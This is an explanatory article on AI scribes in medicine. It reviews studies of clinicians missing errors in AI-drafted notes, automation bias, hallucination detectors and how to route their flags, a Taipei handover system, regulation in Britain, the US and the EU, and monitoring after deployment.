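Biro and colleagues, who counted the errors of two AI scribes, also tested reviewers in a second study in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation and could edit each one before sending it. Four drafts contained a serious error. One misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated Covid vaccination advice, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

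Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%). Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and one corrected all four drafts. Even so, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it without edits. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least 20% of them must have changed something else and left the error in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft.

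The study was small, and its physicians had not met the patients, so doctors who review notes of their own consultations may do better.

Editing also leaves errors in hospital summaries. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers still perceived more invented content in the edited AI summaries than in the edited physician-written ones, although it was usually not severe. The editors had only ten minutes to read the record and three to edit, which may have led them to leave more errors.

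### Automation bias and alert fatigue

A course on AI doesn't eliminate automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a computer's output. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with serious errors planted in it. About 70% of each group consulted the model, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped.

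In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was seriously wrong in three of the cases. One group also received a nudge that, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's entry for the trial, combined information about the model's usual accuracy with a colour for each case showing how much confidence the advice deserved.

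These colours show confidence rather than severity, although they resemble graded flags. None of these trials compared severity-graded flags with plain flags or no flags, so they can't show whether grades help clinicians catch more of the dangerous errors. A hospital could test this by giving the same notes with planted errors to three groups of clinicians, one for each condition, and counting the critical errors each group leaves in.

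Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after too many false ones. Clinicians using prescribing software, for example, often override warnings about drug interactions. A text detector could easily cause the same problem, since about four in five flags are wrong at realistic error rates. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* also warns that reviewing large numbers of generated notes may lead to fatigue and a loss of diagnostic skill. The article suggests that the physician should write the note and the model should review it. It offers no measurements to support this proposal, which would give up much of the time that scribes save.

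A detector can make review worse if clinicians stop reading the text it doesn't flag. The table shows the share of errors left in the signed notes if clinicians catch 30% of errors without help, roughly as in Biro and colleagues' study, and correct 90% of the errors that a detector flags.

| Detector's sensitivity | Clinicians still read unflagged text | Clinicians read only the flags |
|---|---|---|
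| No detector | 70% | – |
| 20% | 58% | 82% |
| 33% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 22% | 28% |

In this example, a detector that finds less than a third of the errors does more harm than good if clinicians rely on it completely. Of Fox and colleagues' two omission checks, one fell below that level on the benchmark and the other was only slightly above it. The screen should therefore state what the detector has not checked, because clinicians could otherwise take the absence of flags to mean that nothing is missing.

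### Routing each grade

A system can respond to a possible error by blocking the text, requiring the clinician to confirm it, highlighting it, or only logging it for later analysis.

| Action | When to use it | Example | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Critical details that software can copy from a reliable record | A generated temperature | The recorded value and its time |
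| Require confirmation | Flagged claims where an error would be critical | An aspirin allergy after an inaudible answer | The transcript line and a choice of "correct", "wrong" or "unknown" |
| Highlight | Flagged claims where an error would be supporting | "Lives alone", which nobody said | A mark in the text, which does not prevent signing |
| Log | Flagged claims where an error would be peripheral | A garbled pleasantry | Nothing |

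Blocking every claim with a critical flag would be a mistake. If only 20% of critical flags point to a critical error, the system would mostly remove statements that are correct or contain less serious errors, and deleting a real allergy can be as dangerous as inventing one. Blocking works best when the system can replace the generated text with something more reliable. Clinicians should answer each required confirmation separately, because they would soon click a "confirm all" button out of habit.

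Routing greatly reduces interruptions. In the invented example of 6,800 claims used earlier to score graded output, the detector raised 423 flags. At 90 claims per note, that is 5.6 flags per note, of which 1.2 are critical and would require an answer. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would answer about 24 critical flags, which would take six minutes at 15 seconds each.

In the same example, wrong grades would mean that five of the 30 critical errors were only highlighted and one went straight to the log, where nobody would see it before signing. This is another reason to use the higher grade when in doubt.

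### Vital signs in Taiwanese handover notes

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at three Taipei hospitals. Its developers chose the first option, blocking. At the end of a shift, the nurse selects a patient, and the software collects data from the hospital's systems. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, then drafts each section of the handover note from a separate prompt, and the nurse edits and confirms the result.

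For the vital signs, the model was prompted to list the temperature, pulse, blood pressure and other readings from the past eight hours. During testing, it sometimes added an average temperature that was not in the record. Even a correct average can hide a fever, as when readings of 36.8, 36.9 and 39.1 °C average 37.6 °C.

The developers first told the model to use only the data supplied and add no new values, and they required a nurse to check every note. They judged the remaining risk clinically unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They kept it for radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable, although they did not formally measure its accuracy.

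Displaying vital signs directly from the record was sensible because rewriting a list of readings adds almost nothing. A detector would have caught some of the invented temperatures, but displaying the record removes the risk of invented readings. The same argument applies to blood glucose and laboratory results, which the model also had to copy, but the article reports the change only for vital signs.

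Review is also hard to measure from the system's logs. Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, but the developers did not record whether an edit corrected an error or only changed the style. At one hospital, each of the three shifts has the same number of edited drafts in October as in November, which is probably a copying mistake.

The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes. The article reports drafting and review times separately, but review makes up about 87% of the total in every hospital, shift and month. The developers therefore seem to have divided the total by a fixed ratio, so the figures can't show how long nurses spent reviewing.

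### Evidence from hospitals and surgeries

Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two commercial scribes or to usual practice for two months (*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, 2025). Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. The physicians used the scribes in about 15,000 visits and reported one mild adverse event.

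They also reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", at 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. These survey ratings reflect only the errors that physicians noticed. If physicians miss two thirds of serious errors, as in the study of patient messages, such ratings will be too favourable.

British family doctors also reported mixed results in *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey. Of the 141 respondents who used a scribe, 55% rated its notes better than standard ones. But 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant to critical implications.

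An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York used a detector to measure errors in summaries from a tool built into the patient record system of seven hospitals. The detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content and flagged 11.79% of them. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), which summarises the results, concludes that the AI fabricated nearly one in eight facts, but a flag from the detector does not prove that a fact was fabricated.

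The team had validated the detector on five summaries, where it agreed with physicians on all but nine of 295 units (96.95%). If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be just under 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and almost 15% if all were missed errors. Five summaries are also too few to represent seven hospitals.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, so a summary could omit a great deal without containing a false statement for a detector to flag. When the team generated summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning. A check on one draft is therefore weak evidence about the next, and the detector has to run again whenever a clinician regenerates the text.

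Patients find some errors that clinicians miss. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people volunteered. One patient, who was also a health professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had to ask for a correction. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text.

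Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports further cases from Healthwatch England, citing the Guardian. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. Another note recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

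These stories show that clinicians sometimes sign notes without catching serious errors, but not how often this happens. Healthwatch England itself says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes.

### Who requires what

In Great Britain, the rules depend on what the manufacturer says the product is for. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK medicines and devices regulator, treats a scribe as an administrative tool if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. The guidance treats a scribe as a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or if it only summarises but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

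The guidance gives nine examples, and none is a hallucination detector. The closest is a product that reminds clinicians of potentially missing data, which they can accept or reject. That product is not a device as long as it isn't meant to produce new information that affects clinical decisions. A detector that only compares a note with the transcript would probably not be a device either. A severity grade is harder to classify because it adds a judgement about clinical consequences, and a detector that recommended a different dose would look much more like a device. A vendor that sells a risk-graded classifier should ask the regulator before making claims about patient safety.

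The guidance also calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and says manufacturers should try safer design first. Most detector flags are warnings, whereas displaying recorded vital signs, as the Taipei hospitals do, is a design change.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the safety standard DCB0129 to suppliers of all digital products, whether or not the product is a medical device. This includes a detector sold to the NHS, although the standard sets no minimum sensitivity. Hospitals must also audit notes, review incidents, and collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

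Doctors' organisations have criticised this division of responsibility. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the complaint that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products they were never trained to assess. The evidence on planted errors supports that concern.

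The British rules may soon change. England's health safety investigators announced an inquiry on 6 August 2026, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that in October the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support from the medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It also excludes some decision support software for health professionals, if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. A detector that displays the relevant transcript line has a better case for the second exclusion than one that shows only a score.

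The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which also applies in Northern Ireland, places software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Products in these classes need outside certification. Neither the American nor the European law mentions hallucination detectors, so a detector's status depends on its intended use.

### Monitoring after launch

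A hospital can't tell from the flags alone whether its detector still works. If flags become rarer, the AI scribe may be making fewer errors, or the detector may have stopped recognising them. Reviewers therefore have to check a random sample of unflagged text against the transcript.

Small samples reliably reveal only large changes in the error rate. Suppose 5% of unflagged notes normally contain a major error, and an update doubles the rate to 10%. A team that checks 100 notes a month and raises the alarm at ten errors would have a false alarm in about 3% of normal months and miss the doubled rate in 45% of months after the update. If the team checked 300 notes a month and raised the alarm at 23 errors, it would miss the doubled rate in only about 7% of months. A team that can't check 300 notes every month should save its largest samples for the weeks after an update.

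The sample should include enough patients with strong accents, speech impairments or interpreters to report their results separately. NHS England warns that transcription may be less accurate for some accents and speech disorders.

Incident reports can reveal rare errors that a sample of a few hundred notes would miss, but they can't give an error rate because people report only what they notice. English hospitals enter incidents in their local systems, which feed a national database, and NHS England also tells them to report concerns about medical devices to the MHRA. Healthwatch England wants patients to know whom to contact about an error in their record. For each report, the team needs the transcript, the original draft, the signed note, the detector's output and the version of every model involved. If the supplier has already deleted the recording, nobody can tell whether the scribe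 mistranscribed the patient's words or invented the statement.

General quality scores are a weaker form of monitoring because their averages are reassuring only about the typical note. Consultant360 reports that Afshar and colleagues saw no drift in the performance of the scribe they tested in a randomised trial, with average quality scores between 3.97 and 4.99 out of five.

The team also has to retest after any change to the scribe's model, the note template, the speech recognition, or the detector's own model or instructions. Even a small edit to a prompt needs a test, as Fox and colleagues showed by changing only their judge's instruction. The retest has two parts:

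1. Run the old and new detectors on the same labelled notes. Any difference in the results comes from the detector.
2. Have clinicians label a fresh sample of notes from the updated scribe, and run the detector on them. The old notes can't show whether it recognises new kinds of error.

A hospital can retest a scribe after an update only if it knows about the update. NHS England tells hospital boards to secure contractual rights to audit products and manage changes, including updates to the supplier's AI model. The contract should require notice before each update and let the hospital keep the old version until the retest is finished. The hospital should also decide in advance which results would make it switch the scribe off and who has the authority to do so.
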